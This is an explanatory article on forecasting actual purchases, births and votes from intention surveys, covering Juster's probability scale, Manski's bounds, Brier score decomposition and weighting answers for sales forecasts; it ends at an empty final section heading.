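# Forecasting actual behaviour from purchase and voting intention surveys

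## What intention surveys are for and how their forecasts are scored

In an intention survey, people state whether they plan or expect to do something, such as buy a car, have a child or vote, and a forecaster uses the answers to estimate how many of them will do it. According to *Consumers' Purchase Intentions and their Behavior* (Morwitz, 2012), the standard commercial question is how likely the respondent is to buy a certain product within a given number of months, with five possible answers from "definitely will buy" to "definitely will not buy". Some surveys instead ask for a yes or no, or for a number, as on the Juster scale, which runs from 0 (almost no chance of buying) to 10 (practically certain).

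Morwitz cites a 1989 finding by Jamieson and Bass that 70 to 90 per cent of market research suppliers' clients regularly measured purchase intentions. A firm with a new product has no past sales to extrapolate, so it tests the idea on a sample of consumers and uses their answers to decide whether a launch is worth the money. For existing products, *Sales Forecasts for Existing Consumer Products and Services* (Armstrong, Morwitz and Kumar, 2000) describes manufacturers who monitor intentions for early signs of a shift in buying so that they can adjust production in time. *Forecasting Physicians' Prescription Behavior from Their Stated Intentions* (Wu, Morwitz and Eatwell, 2026) applies the method to doctors' prescribing.

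Election pollsters also ask about intentions, though not always directly. They may ask voters to predict their vote ("For whom do you expect to vote?") or to choose based on what they know now ("For whom would you vote if the election were held today?"). Manski (1989), in *The Use of Intentions Data to Predict Behavior*, points out that one person can sensibly answer the two questions differently. A voter may choose a candidate today but expect to vote against him because she thinks a medical report due before polling day will probably be bad.

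The American government surveys began because of concern about wartime savings. Households had put away large sums, and in 1946 the Federal Reserve sponsored a national survey, under the psychologist George Katona, partly to find out whether people were about to spend the money on durable goods such as cars and appliances. Edwards (2011) describes what followed in *Observing Attitudes, Intentions and Expectations (1945-1973)*. Katona's group at the University of Michigan ran a successor survey from 1947, although Katona wanted to understand consumers and the Federal Reserve mostly wanted to predict sales. The Census Bureau started a quarterly survey of buying intentions alone in 1959, and in 1966 replaced it with one that asked people how likely they were to buy, expressed as a probability. That series missed the fall in new-car sales that began in late 1969, and the Bureau ended it in 1973.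 Plans and purchases had moved together in the programme's early years, but plans predicted purchases poorly once the strong trend of the 1960s disappeared from the figures.

### Why people do not do what they said

Suppose a hundred people say they will buy a car this year and sixty of them do. *Stated intentions and purchase behavior* (Sun and Morwitz, 2010) collects explanations for this kind of gap from marketing and psychology. People's reports may be biased, their circumstances may change, or a sincere and unchanged intention may still not lead to a purchase, perhaps because the shop has run out. The gap may also arise without anyone having made a mistake.

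Survey respondents are often uncertain about the future. Juster (1966), in *What Does an Intentions Survey Measure?*, imagines a man who sees three chances in ten that his income will rise slightly and one in ten that it will fall a lot. Whether he says he expects more income or less, his answer leaves out most of what he knows. Manski gives an extreme case in which every respondent has a 51 per cent chance of working next year, knows it, and answers a yes-or-no question with the more likely outcome. They all say yes, but only about half of them work, even though each gave the best answer available.

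Purchases can also exceed stated intentions. In an invented example, ten of a hundred households have a 70 per cent chance of buying a car, and the other ninety have a 10 per cent chance. If the ten say they plan to buy and the ninety honestly say they don't, the survey records ten intended purchases. On average, though, sixteen households buy, seven from the first group and nine from the second. People who state no plan to buy seldom do, but they can account for most purchases because there are so many of them. Armstrong and colleagues report that they did so in many studies.

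Circumstances also change after the interview. Morwitz's examples include a lost job, a big house repair, a delayed launch and a rise in interest rates, any of which can prevent a planned purchase. A car breakdown can instead force someone to buy a replacement they had not intended to buy. This overlaps with uncertainty, since a careful respondent will already have allowed for the chance of a breakdown. For forecasting, it matters more whether these surprises affect people separately or all together. Separate surprises partly offset each other, and Armstrong and colleagues expect them to have little effect on a one-year car forecast if the sample is adequate. Sun and Morwitz give the example of a 30 per cent cut in computer prices a few months after the survey, which pushes every respondent the same way, so a larger sample would not average out its effect.

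A gap between stated intentions and later behaviour does not necessarily mean that circumstances changed. In the American National Fertility Survey of 1970, 40.5 per cent of the women intended to have more children, and over the next five years 34.0 per cent did. Westoff and Ryder, who analysed the survey, suggested that the women had failed to foresee how bad the times would be for childbearing. Manski replied that the gap needs no such explanation. If each woman gave the more likely outcome as her answer, the share who went on to have children could fall anywhere between about 20 and 70 per cent, a range that includes the observed 34 per cent.

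Some answers, though, are inaccurate on the day people give them. Juster suspected that some of his respondents reported what they would like to do. They "definitely plan to buy" if everything works out, but it rarely does. Sun and Morwitz add that people overreport behaviour that does them credit and exaggerate their demand for new products, especially high-technology ones, and that some pick the first tolerable answer to finish the question. In their statistical model, each respondent has a true level of intention and a level he might tick regardless, and he reports whichever is higher. They don't claim that people actually think this way. But because this rule can raise answers and never lower them, the model captures why such errors don't cancel out when the answers are added up.

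Manski's reasoning gives a rough test for inaccurate answers. If "yes" means "more likely than not", at least half of those who say yes should go on to act, and at most half of those who say no. He applied this test to a national sample of the high-school class of 1972, who said in autumn 1973 what they expected to be doing in October 1974. Their answers about work passed, since 80 per cent of the men who expected to be working were, compared with 42 per cent of the men who did not expect to be. Their answers about vocational courses failed, since only 16 per cent of the 1,929 men who expected to be taking one were doing so. If the men had answered honestly, uncertainty about the future could not have produced a figure that low unless some event affected the whole group at once, and Manski could not think of one. He declined to guess at the reason. The follow-up question was worded slightly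 differently, but that seems unlikely to explain so large a gap.

A forecast for a country or a market also covers people who did not answer the survey, so it can be wrong even if every answer is true. Suppose 300 of a town's 1,000 households are thinking about buying a new car. Car surveys interest them, so 60 per cent of them reply, compared with 30 per cent of the other 700. That makes 180 replies from interested households and 210 from the rest, so interested households are 30 per cent of the town but 46 per cent of the sample. This is called non-response bias, and correcting for exaggeration does not remove it, because the answers were already accurate. A milder version of the problem arises within households. The American census surveys of the 1960s asked whether "any member of this family" expected to buy a car, and the person who answered may not have been the one who made that decision.

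Armstrong and colleagues repeat six conditions that Armstrong listed in 1985 for when intention surveys are worth using: the event is important to respondents, they have a plan, they can carry it out, new information is unlikely to change it before the forecast period ends, the people answering are the ones who make the decision, and they report correctly. Buying a car within the year meets most of these conditions, but buying a candy bar within the month does not, even though many people will do so.

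### Scoring a forecast

The natural benchmark for a forecast's error is the base rate, which is the share of the whole population that performs the behaviour, whatever they said beforehand. In the fertility survey it was 34.0 per cent. Someone who knew only that figure could assign every woman a 34 per cent chance without reading any answers. Merkle and Hartman (2018), in *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments*, call this imaginary forecaster a base rate judge. If forecasts based on the survey are no more accurate than the base rate judge's, the survey has not helped to predict who will act.

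Signed bias is the average forecast minus the outcome. The fertility answers, taken at face value, give 40.5 − 34.0 = +6.5 percentage points, where a positive value means that stated intentions were too high overall. Signed bias measures error in the total and does not show how accurate the forecasts are for individuals.

Two further measures deal with individuals. Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match observed frequencies. If answers are well calibrated, about 30 per cent of the people who give themselves a 30 per cent chance of acting will act. Discrimination is how well the answers separate those who will act from those who won't. The fertility survey did well on discrimination, since 66 per cent of the women who intended to have more children had them, against 12 per cent of those who did not intend to. The same answers were poorly calibrated if read as certainties, because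 all of the women who said "yes" and none of those who said "no" should then have had more children.

The Brier score combines these in a single number. It is the mean squared difference between stated probability and outcome:

B = (1/n) × Σ (pᵢ − xᵢ)²

Here n is the number of people, pᵢ is the probability stated for person i, and xᵢ is 1 if that person acts and 0 if not. Scores range from 0, which is perfect, to 1, the worst possible. A judge who states the base rate b for every person scores b × (1 − b).

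Its inventor was a meteorologist at the US Weather Bureau. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, wanted a score that would not tempt forecasters to say something other than what they believed, and squaring the difference achieves that. Someone who believes the chance of rain is 30 per cent, and is right, can expect a score of 0.21 by saying so and 0.30 by rounding down to zero. (Brier summed over both outcomes, rain and no rain, so his published figures are twice as large. His ten sample forecasts scored 0.19 in his version, against 0.42 for stating the base rate every time; halve both to compare them with the numbers here.)

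For the fertility survey, counting every "yes" as 100 per cent and every "no" as zero gives a Brier score of about 0.21, based on the percentages above. Forecasting the base rate for every woman gives 0.22, so taking the answers literally is barely better than ignoring them, even though they separated the women well. Counting "yes" as 66 per cent and "no" as 12 per cent lowers the score to about 0.15. That conversion uses hindsight, so it makes the survey look better than it should, but it shows that the literal reading wasted most of the information in the answers.

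### Ten respondents

The average forecast can be correct even when the individual forecasts do not help predict who will buy. For example, if five people say they have a 70 per cent chance of buying a car this year and five say 10 per cent, the average forecast is 40 per cent. That average is correct if four of the ten buy, even if two of the buyers come from each group.

| Respondent | Stated chance | Bought a car | Squared difference |
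|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | yes | 0.09 |
| 2 | 70% | yes | 0.09 |
| 3 | 70% | no | 0.49 |
| 4 | 70% | no | 0.49 |
| 5 | 70% | no | 0.49 |
| 6 | 10% | yes | 0.81 |
| 7 | 10% | yes | 0.81 |
| 8 | 10% | no | 0.01 |
| 9 | 10% | no | 0.01 |
| 10 | 10% | no | 0.01 |
| Average | 40% | 4 of 10 | 0.33 |

Signed bias is zero, and a car dealer who had ordered four cars would have had the right number. But two of the five confident people bought, and so did two of the five doubtful ones, so stated intentions don't help predict which people bought.

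The forecasts do poorly on the Brier score, however. They score 0.33, whereas giving everybody the base rate of 40 per cent would score 0.24, and giving everybody 50 per cent would score 0.25. If the ten statements and the four sales stayed the same but all four buyers came from the people who said 70 per cent, signed bias would still be zero, but the Brier score would fall to 0.09.

Merkle and Hartman set out a way of splitting the score, due to Murphy in 1973, that locates the fault:

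Brier score = uncertainty + miscalibration − discrimination

Uncertainty is the base rate judge's score, 0.24. Miscalibration is the average squared gap between each group's stated probability and its buying rate. One group said 70 per cent and the other said 10, but both bought at a rate of 40 per cent, so each gap is 0.3 and the term is 0.3² = 0.09. Discrimination is the average squared gap between each group's buying rate and the base rate, which is zero here because both groups bought at the base rate. Adding uncertainty and miscalibration gives 0.33. Checking calibration alone would not be enough, because if all ten people had said 40 per cent, they would have been perfectly calibrated but their answers would have been just as useless for telling buyers from the rest.

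Any report of results should still list signed bias separately, without squaring it. Merkle and Hartman warn that calibration-in-the-large, the squared gap between the average forecast and the base rate, tends to look tiny. If the base rate is 40 per cent and the average forecast is 50 per cent, the measure is only 0.01 on the one-event scale used here, but a manufacturer relying on that forecast would build 25 per cent more cars than people buy.

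Even if the dealer wants only the total, he has reason to care about individual scores once he runs the survey again. Suppose that next year seven people say 70 per cent and three say 10 per cent, and that their answers are as uninformative as before. The average forecast rises to 52 per cent, so the dealer orders a fifth car, but only four people buy.

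## Choosing the question: a yes or no, or a probability

A car dealer can score people's stated chances of buying only if an interviewer asked for them. The traditional intention question asks only for a yes or no, so a household with a 30 per cent chance of buying and a household with no chance both answer no. How much this matters depends on what a forecaster can infer from the yes-or-no answers, and on whether people can give a sensible estimate of their chances.

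### How much a yes or no can tell a forecaster

Manski imagined ideal respondents to find an upper limit on how useful their answers could be to a forecaster. Each respondent knows her own chance of acting, given what she can know on the day of the survey, and answers honestly. She thinks saying yes and not acting is as bad as saying no and acting, so she says yes when her chance is at least one half.

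Let Y be the share of people who say yes. Between half and all of them will act, and between none and half of the people who say no. Weighting the two groups by their size gives the limits for the whole population:

Lowest rate = Y × ½ + (1 − Y) × 0 = Y/2

Highest rate = Y × 1 + (1 − Y) × ½ = Y/2 + ½

If 20 per cent say yes, the true rate can be anywhere from 10 to 60 per cent. It is 10 per cent if everyone who said yes has a 50 per cent chance of buying and everyone who said no has no chance. It is 60 per cent if everyone who said yes is certain to buy and everyone who said no has just under a 50 per cent chance. The range is always 50 points wide, and interviewing more people does not narrow it, because it does not come from sampling error.

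Knowing who the respondents are doesn't help much either. If a woman says she won't buy a car, her answer puts her chance of buying one between zero and 50 per cent, whether she is rich or poor. But if researchers add the yes or no to a standard statistical model as one more predictor, next to income and age, a high enough income can lift the predicted chance for someone who said no above 50 per cent, which Manski's assumptions rule out.

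The threshold of one half is an assumption. Juster's *Anticipations and Purchases* (1964) pointed out that "planning" to buy a car within a year means different things to different people. One person has only thought about it, while another has worked out next year's budget and visited showrooms. Juster suggested that people who say they plan to buy could have chances of buying that range from about 25 per cent to certainty.

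By the same reasoning, if the threshold is t instead of one half, the true rate lies between t × Y and Y + t × (1 − Y). If 20 per cent say yes and everyone uses a threshold of 25 per cent, the true rate is between 5 and 40 per cent. With a threshold of 75 per cent, it is between 15 and 80 per cent. A forecaster who knows only that people's thresholds lie between 25 and 75 per cent has to allow for a true rate anywhere from 5 to 80 per cent.

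Some surveys offer a third answer, such as the fertility question in the US Census Bureau's Current Population Survey, which let women say that they were uncertain whether they would have more children. Suppose every woman said no if her chance of having more children was below one third, yes if it was above two thirds, and uncertain if it was in between. The range would then shrink to 33 points. For example, if 20 per cent said yes, 20 per cent were uncertain and 60 per cent said no, the true rate would lie between 20 and 53 per cent. But this works only if women agree on where "uncertain" begins and ends and the forecaster knows those limits. Manski noted that women may well not agree, which would make their answers hard to interpret.

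He also checked whether the answers of the high-school class of 1972 fell within the limits. The table compares the share who expected each activity with the share who reported doing it a year later.

| Activity in October 1974 | Expected it | Range allowed | Did it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Academic courses, men | 43% | 22–72% | 33% |
| Academic courses, women | 38% | 19–69% | 30% |
| Vocational courses, men | 17% | 9–59% | 5% |
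| Vocational courses, women | 15% | 8–58% | 5% |
| Armed forces, men | 9% | 5–55% | 8% |
| Armed forces, women | 1.4% | 0.7–50.7% | 0.9% |
| Homemaker, men | 2% | 1–51% | 0.5% |
| Homemaker, women | 32% | 16–66% | 27% |

Vocational courses fall below the range for both sexes, and so does homemaking for men. Of the 246 men who expected to be homemakers, only 9 per cent were. The other activities fall within it, but the range is 50 points wide, so this is a weak test. A more informative result is that in all eight rows fewer people did the activity than had expected to. Honest uncertainty alone would probably not produce such a consistent shortfall, because when an activity is uncommon, the small chances of the many people who say no should sometimes push the total above the number who said yes.

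The National Fertility Survey gave another mixed result. Women's answers about whether they would have more children passed Manski's test, but the interviewers had also asked the women who said yes whether they intended to have the next child within two years. Of those who intended to, 41 per cent had a child within two years, compared with 29 per cent of those who did not. The first figure should have been at least 50 per cent. Conditions that made all the women less likely to have children might explain the shortfall, but they would not explain why the two groups' figures were so close. The women seem to have had a much better idea of whether they would have another child than of when.

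If the interviewer asks for the probability itself, the average answer is the expected rate under the same best-case assumptions, so the 50-point range shrinks to a single figure. When Manski wrote in 1989, survey researchers very rarely asked for probabilities. Most seemed to believe that people could answer an intention question sensibly but not a question about chances, and he could not tell whether they had any evidence for this.

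### The buyers who say no

Juster had come to the same conclusion a quarter of a century earlier, from data on who bought what. In *Anticipations and Purchases* he proposed that people who say they intend to buy mean only that their chance is high enough to make yes a better answer than no. The share of the population that buys is then

x = p × r + (1 − p) × s

where p is the share who say they intend to buy, r is the rate at which those people buy, and s is the rate at which everyone else does.

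A yes-or-no question can miss a change in demand among people who answer no. In a hypothetical town, 10 per cent of households say they intend to buy a car, and 40 per cent of them do. Of the other households, 7 per cent also buy one. Intenders contribute 4 percentage points and the rest contribute 6.3, so 10.3 per cent of all households buy a car, and 61 per cent of the buyers had said they did not intend to. If banks then ease credit and the second group's chance of buying rises from 7 to 9 per cent, but no household changes its answer from no to yes, a new survey will again find 10 per cent intending to buy. However, 12.1 per cent of households will now buy, which is 17 per cent more cars.

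Juster (1966), in *Consumer Buying Intentions and Purchase Probability*, thought this partly explained why intention surveys had forecast so poorly. The people who say no also account for most of the year-to-year change in purchases of durable goods. An intention survey counts them, but it cannot show whether their chances of buying have gone up or down.

His main evidence that people were reporting a chance rather than a settled decision came from surveys that asked different groups of households differently worded questions. When the wording was looser, more households said yes, and purchase rates were lower both among those who said yes and among those who said no. This would happen if households said yes whenever their chance of buying was above some threshold, and looser wording lowered that threshold. In a group of 100 households, for example, 5 might have an 80 per cent chance of buying,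 15 a 40 per cent chance and 80 a 5 per cent chance. If asked whether they will "definitely" buy, only the first 5 say yes. They buy at a rate of 80 per cent, and the other 95 at about 11 per cent. If asked whether they might buy, 20 say yes, and the rates drop to 50 and 5 per cent, although 14 households buy in either case. Both rates drop because the 15 households that switch to yes are more likely to buy than the 80 that still say no, but less likely than the 5 that had already said yes.

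Juster considered two other explanations, but the data fit neither. The first was that people can tell only a high chance from a low one. If so, a change of wording should leave either the number of intenders or their purchase rate unchanged, but it changed both. The second was that there are three kinds of household: those that will buy, those that won't, and those waiting to see what happens. If so, nearly all the definite intenders should buy and almost none of the definite non-intenders should, but the actual rates were far from that. Juster accepted that some events do divide people into three groups. For example, most couples know whether they will have a baby in the next six months, because the woman is either well into a pregnancy or she isn't.

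The answer to a yes-or-no question also depends on its verb. Juster used himself as an example in the 1966 study. He had made no arrangements to take his family on holiday the following summer, but very probably would. He would say yes if an interviewer asked whether he "expected" to go, that he didn't know if asked whether he "intended" to, and no if asked whether he "planned" to. Asked for the chances, he would say about nine out of ten, which is the only one of these answers that is much use for forecasting the number of holidays.

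A person facing a yes-or-no question has to estimate both her own chance of buying and how high that chance must be for the interviewer to want a yes. The forecaster needs only the first. Juster argued that anyone who can compare the two must already have a fair idea of her own chance, and might as well report it. Nearly all the Census Bureau interviewers who had worked with both kinds of question told him that people found the probability question easier.

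### Juster's scale and the Census Bureau experiment

An early attempt to collect purchase probabilities seemed to show that people did not have them in mind. In an experiment that Ferber and Piskie reported in 1965, interviewers asked 97 households, with the better-off overrepresented, whether they had any plans to buy various products before the end of the year. They then handed over a card called a "Plan-o-meter", marked from 10 down to 0. Only the top, the middle ("fifty-fifty") and the bottom ("no plans at all") were labelled in words, and the answers clustered at those three points. Dividing the households into two groups, high and low, predicted purchases about as well as the full scale did, so the eleven steps appeared to be no improvement on a plain intention question.

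Juster replied that this was a plain intention question, because the interviewers had asked about plans, not chances. A household with no plan but a fair chance of buying would have marked 0, just as it would have answered no in an ordinary survey. The share of zeros was about the same as the share of noes an ordinary survey would have found. He thought the printed words caused the pile-ups, and the next two experiments let him check.

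The first was a pilot in a Detroit suburb in November 1963, with a non-random sample of 192 households. Interviewers now asked about "the chances" of buying, and every mark on the card had a description. The answers spread out more, but many people still chose 5. It was the only mark whose description included a number ("50-50"), and Juster suspected that the descriptions around it were too vague to help much. Interviewers also sometimes suggested fifty-fifty to people who hesitated. For the full experiment, he and the Census Bureau rewrote the descriptions to give odds for every mark, and that version became known as the Juster scale.

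| Mark | Detroit pilot, 1963 | Census Bureau experiment, 1964 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Absolutely certain to buy | Certain, practically certain (99 in 100) |
| 9 | Almost certain to buy | Almost sure (9 in 10) |
| 8 | Much better than even chance | Very probable (8 in 10) |
| 7 | Somewhat better than even chance | Probable (7 in 10) |
| 6 | Slightly better than even chance | Good possibility (6 in 10) |
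| 5 | About even chance (50-50) | Fairly good possibility (5 in 10) |
| 4 | Slightly less than even chance | Fair possibility (4 in 10) |
| 3 | Somewhat less than even chance | Some possibility (3 in 10) |
| 2 | Much less than even chance | Slight possibility (2 in 10) |
| 1 | Almost no chance | Very slight possibility (1 in 10) |
| 0 | Absolutely no chance | No chance, almost no chance (1 in 100) |

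With the new labels, answers no longer piled up at 5, and for some goods fewer people chose 5 than the marks on either side. This supports Juster's interpretation of the Plan-o-meter, at least for the middle of the scale.

The experiment used a random sample of about 800 households that had just answered the Bureau's regular intentions survey in July 1964. Interviewers went back a few days later, explained the card, let people practise on other questions, and asked about "the prospects that some member of your family will buy" a car within 6, 12 and 24 months. They also asked about refrigerators, washing machines, clothes dryers, dishwashers, air conditioners and television sets. In late January 1965 they returned to find out what the households had bought. Juster excluded the fifth or so of the sample that had not given the second interview on time. His analysis of car purchases uses roughly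 400 households and 67 purchases.

About 10 per cent of the sample had answered "don't know" in the intentions survey, and all of them gave a probability. The probability question also helped to separate likely from unlikely buyers among the people who had said no. Of 300 such households, the 180 that marked 0 for all three periods bought 8 cars, while the 120 that marked something higher for at least one period bought 24. A household in the second group was therefore about four and a half times as likely to buy, though an intention survey would have treated both groups alike. Among people who had said they would or might buy, the six-month probabilities hardly helped to predict who did.

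Juster then used regression to measure how much of the difference between buyers and non-buyers each set of answers explained. The probabilities explained about 18 per cent of the variation in car purchases and the intentions about 9 per cent. For used cars alone, the figures were about 18 and 7 per cent. The probabilities also explained almost twice as much of the variation in purchases of household goods as the intentions did. In the car equation, the intention answers added nothing once the probabilities were included. Their F ratio, a test statistic that is around 1 for random numbers, fell from 9.1 to 0.8. For household goods it fell from 8.0 to 4.1, so the intention answers still added some information there.

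Even perfect answers would explain far less than 100 per cent of the variance in purchases, so 18 per cent is better than it sounds. A household either buys a car or doesn't, while its chance of buying is usually somewhere in between. Suppose 10 per cent of households have a 70 per cent chance of buying, the rest have a 10 per cent chance, and all of them report their chance exactly. The variance of the chances is 0.0324 and the variance of the outcomes is 0.1344, so the answers would explain 24 per cent.

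The doubling depended heavily on which period people were asked about. On their own, the six-month probabilities explained only about 11 per cent of car purchases over the six months, not much more than the intentions did. The 12-month probabilities explained 18 per cent of the same purchases and the 24-month ones 15 per cent. Oddly, then, asking about the next two years predicted the next six months better than asking about those six months. Juster put this down to caution, because people tended to place a purchase later than they would make it. Households that marked 0 for six months bought 42 per cent of the cars, while those that marked 0 for 24 months bought only 12 per cent. A forecaster can allow for this caution by asking about a longer period than the one being forecast.

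Respondents' caution also made the forecast total too low. On average, they gave a 12 per cent chance of buying a car within six months, but 17 per cent of households bought one, a signed bias of −5 points. The gap would probably have been wider without the strikes at the car makers that autumn, which had left new cars in short supply. The Detroit pilot had also underestimated purchases, with an average chance of 17 per cent and a purchase rate of 22 per cent. Correcting such a bias requires a conversion table fitted to what people later did.

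The results for household goods were weaker. Interviewers had asked about 12 months, but Juster had purchase data for only six, so even accurate answers should have been about twice the purchase rate. In those six months, 18 per cent of the answers of 7, 8 or 9 were followed by a purchase, as were 23 per cent of the answers of 10, though there were only 13 of those. Only 1.7 per cent of the answers of 0 were followed by a purchase, but there were 2,111 of them, so they account for about 36 of the 62 purchases. Juster had criticised the yes-or-no question because most buyers are among the people who say no, and his own scale has the same problem for products that few people buy.

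He could not say why household goods did worse, but people may have misunderstood what the chances referred to. A family with an 80 per cent chance of buying one of four appliances, and equally likely to choose any of them, should give each a chance of 2 in 10. Some families may have given each one 8 in 10 instead.

The comparison was also slightly uneven. The probability question always came second, so people had a few days to think, and one or two bought the item in the meantime. It also came with an explanation and practice that the intentions survey lacked. In about a quarter of the households, a different family member answered the second time, which might have made the comparison less precise. These differences seem unlikely to explain the gap between the 8 cars and the 24.

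A more serious limit is that the experiment compared households at one point in time, while forecasters mostly want to know whether next year's sales will be higher than this year's. Juster wrote that only evidence over time could settle the matter. He expected the probability question to do better there too, because it could pick up changes among people who would answer no to the yes-or-no question. But the Census Bureau's probability series missed the fall in new-car sales that began in late 1969. This doesn't show that the yes-or-no question would have done better, but asking for a probability was evidently not enough to make the forecasts reliable.

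Later studies by Gan, Esslemont and Gendall in 1985 and Day and colleagues in 1991 found that probability scales forecast purchases more accurately than intention scales. Brennan's bibliography, *The Juster Purchase Probability Scale*, reports that Juster's scale has consistently outperformed other types, and that researchers have used it to estimate purchase rates, market shares and the amounts people buy. But its accuracy has varied considerably between studies, partly, it seems, because researchers present it in different ways. Its forecasts can also be some way off even when they are more accurate than other scales', as when it put car purchases at 12 per cent and the actual figure was 17.

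### Asking for a percentage

Juster wasn't sure that the words on his card helped. Someone who thinks her chance is 3 in 10 might hesitate to call it "some possibility", or the phrase might change her estimate. The Census Bureau was testing this when he wrote, and he reported that a scale with numbers alone was probably more accurate. The same tests suggested that asking first about things that affect the decision, such as income and repair bills, may help, though apparently not for high-income families.

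A percent-chance question asks for any number from 0 to 100, without the verbal labels and eleven steps of Juster's scale. Manski (2004), in *Measuring Expectations*, recalls that when Juster's study appeared, most economists believed that research on decisions should rest on what people choose rather than what they say. Some market researchers took up the idea of asking for probabilities, but about 25 years passed before economists began to collect such answers systematically. By 2004, several large surveys in the United States, Italy and the Netherlands were doing so, and Manski was suggesting that pollsters ask about voting in the same way.

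One of these was the Survey of Economic Expectations, which Manski designed with Jeff Dominitz. It ran by telephone across the United States from 1994 to 2002 and asked people with jobs for the percent chance that they would lose them in the next 12 months. An older survey, the General Social Survey, had asked whether losing one's job was very likely, fairly likely, not too likely or not at all likely. The experiments that Manski reviews suggest that two people who choose "fairly likely" often mean different things by it. The same person may even mean different things by it when talking about different events.

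Manski and a colleague analysed answers from 3,561 workers, who put their chance of losing their job at 14.7 per cent on average. A quarter said zero, half said 5 per cent or less, and a quarter said 20 per cent or more. At least three quarters would have had to answer no to a yes-or-no question, which would have hidden the difference between a worker who feels safe and one who sees a one-in-five risk.

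Numerical answers can also be combined. The survey then asked people for the chance that, if they lost their job, they would find another at least as good. Someone who gives a 20 per cent chance of losing the job and a 60 per cent chance of replacing it has an 8 per cent chance (20 × 0.4) of ending up worse off. Answers such as "fairly likely" and "somewhat easy" can't be multiplied in this way. The rules of probability also let a researcher check one answer against another, because nobody's chance of earning less than $30,000 can be higher than their chance of earning less than $40,000. Consistent answers are weaker evidence of clear thinking when the interviewer helps. In the survey's income questions, interviewers pointed out such errors as they happened, so the final answers were bound to be consistent.

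Manski defends asking for probabilities against the usual objection that people do not think in them. He argues that a survey only needs a form of answer people are willing and able to use, even if they prefer another. The psychologist Zimmer had argued in the 1980s that people reason about uncertainty in words, so surveys should let them answer in words. Later experiments partly supported him, since most people preferred to describe their own beliefs in words, although they wanted other people's beliefs as numbers. But in a 1993 study by Wallsten and colleagues, virtually everyone was willing to give numbers if the situation called for it. Willingness to answer does not show that the numbers mean much. For purchases, the better evidence is that households that gave Juster higher numbers bought more often.

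A related objection draws on experiments in which Tversky and Kahneman found that people made systematic mistakes when turning statistics into probabilities. Jamieson and Bass, among others, took this as a reason to ask for expectations in words. Manski points out that the experiments never tested verbal answers. People who misjudge the odds will presumably misjudge them whichever way they report them, and the researchers could detect the mistakes only because the answers were numbers. Gigerenzer and his colleagues found that people do much better with counts, such as 30 cases out of 10,000, than with the equivalent 0.3 per cent. Juster's "3 in 10" may have been a good wording for the same reason.

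People may also answer carelessly because nobody pays them for accuracy. In a laboratory, researchers can reward honest answers with a scoring rule like Brier's. This is rarely practical in a survey, because researchers would have to find out later what each person did. It also assumes that people only want the highest average payment and can work out which answer earns it. But researchers don't pay for accurate answers to other survey questions either, and Manski knew of no evidence that the lack of payment does more harm to questions about expectations.

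In the studies Manski reviews, people were as willing to answer percent-chance questions as verbal ones on the same subjects, and they used the whole scale. Sceptics had told him in the early 1990s that people would refuse to answer, or would say only 0, 50 or 100. Most respondents rounded to the nearest 5, except near the ends, where they used single points such as 1, 2, 98 or 99. Explaining the scale first helps. Interviewers in the Survey of Economic Expectations did this with adjectives like Juster's, telling people that 2 or 5 per cent might mean "almost no chance" and 80 per cent "a very good chance". They then asked, as practice, how likely it was to rain the next day.

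Rounding answers to the nearest 5 has little effect on a forecast of the total. It moves an answer by at most 2.5 points, and over many people the upward and downward moves mostly cancel. It would matter for something that only 2 per cent of people do, but people tend to answer more precisely at that end of the scale.

Answers of 50 are more of a problem. Manski reports that they are more common than 40, 45, 55 or 60, though not excessively so. Some people who answer 50 probably do see an even chance, while others may mean that they have no idea. Juster had noticed the same thing in Detroit and pointed out that it need not bias the average, as long as the true chances of people who say 50 are spread evenly above and below 50. An even spread is unlikely for a purchase that few people make. If 200 people in a sample of 1,000 answer 50 because they don't know, and a tenth of them buy, the forecast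 includes 100 buyers from this group instead of 20, which adds 8 percentage points to the predicted rate for the whole sample.

Manski suggests letting people give a range when they cannot settle on one number. Someone with no idea could then answer "between 5 and 90 per cent", and the forecaster could tell her apart from someone who thinks the chance is 50 per cent.

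## Turning purchase answers into a sales forecast

Armstrong and colleagues describe two common shortcuts for turning survey answers into a sales forecast. One is to count everyone who gives a positive answer as a buyer. The other is to convert each answer into a number between 0 and 1 and take the average as the share of people who will buy. Both often give biased forecasts, sometimes too high and sometimes too low. The usual remedy is to weight each answer by the share of people giving it whom the forecaster expects to buy.

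### Weights for a new product

A firm that has never sold the product can't base its weights on past buyers, so it takes them from similar products or industry norms. Armstrong and colleagues cite a 1989 paper by Jamieson and Bass that describes a set of norms used by practitioners. The table below applies three invented sets of weights to one invented sample of answers to the standard five-point question.

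| Answer | Share of sample | Evenly spaced weights | Top-box weights | Steeper weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Definitely will buy | 10% | 100% | 100% | 75% |
| Probably will buy | 25% | 75% | 0% | 25% |
| May or may not buy | 30% | 50% | 0% | 10% |
| Probably will not buy | 20% | 25% | 0% | 5% |
| Definitely will not buy | 15% | 0% | 0% | 2% |
| Forecast share of buyers | | 49% | 10% | 18% |

The top-box rule assumes that everyone who ticks the top answer will buy and that nobody else will. Some of those people won't buy and some of the others will, but the total can still be right if the two errors cancel out. They would not cancel if the steeper weights in the table were the true purchase rates, because 2.5 per cent of the sample would say "definitely" and not buy, while 10.5 per cent would buy after giving some other answer. The rule also ignores any change lower down the scale. If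 a better advertisement moved a tenth of the sample from "may or may not" to "probably", the top-box forecast would stay at 10 per cent, while the forecast from the steeper weights would rise by 1.5 percentage points.

The same answers can support a forecast of 10 per cent or 49 per cent, depending on the weights, and the survey doesn't show which is more accurate. Hsiao, Sun and Morwitz (2002) concluded in *The role of stated intentions in new product purchase forecasting* that forecasters need a conversion scale to estimate true intentions from stated ones. In their models, a weighted average of stated intentions, combined with other information about the respondents, strongly predicted purchases.

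Even correct weights give too high a forecast for a launch. The interviewer has just described the product to every respondent, but many shoppers won't have heard of it in its first year, and others won't find it in their shops. Forecasters allow for this by multiplying:

First purchases = households × converted share × share who know of it × share who can find it

With 10 million households, a converted share of 18 per cent, 40 per cent awareness and distribution that reaches 60 per cent of households, the forecast is 432,000 first purchases. Before the launch, the awareness and distribution figures are only plans. Even if the survey was accurate, sales will be a quarter lower if the advertising makes only 30 per cent of households aware of the product instead of 40.

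Multiplying in this way assumes that awareness and distribution are unrelated. If the firm advertises only where shops stock the product, everyone who knows of it can find it, and the forecast rises to 720,000. The firm can also deduct for distribution twice. If it calculated the weights by following up all respondents from earlier launches, including those whose local shops never stocked the product, the weights already reflect patchy distribution, and multiplying by 60 per cent makes the forecast too low.

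### Learning the weights from past buyers

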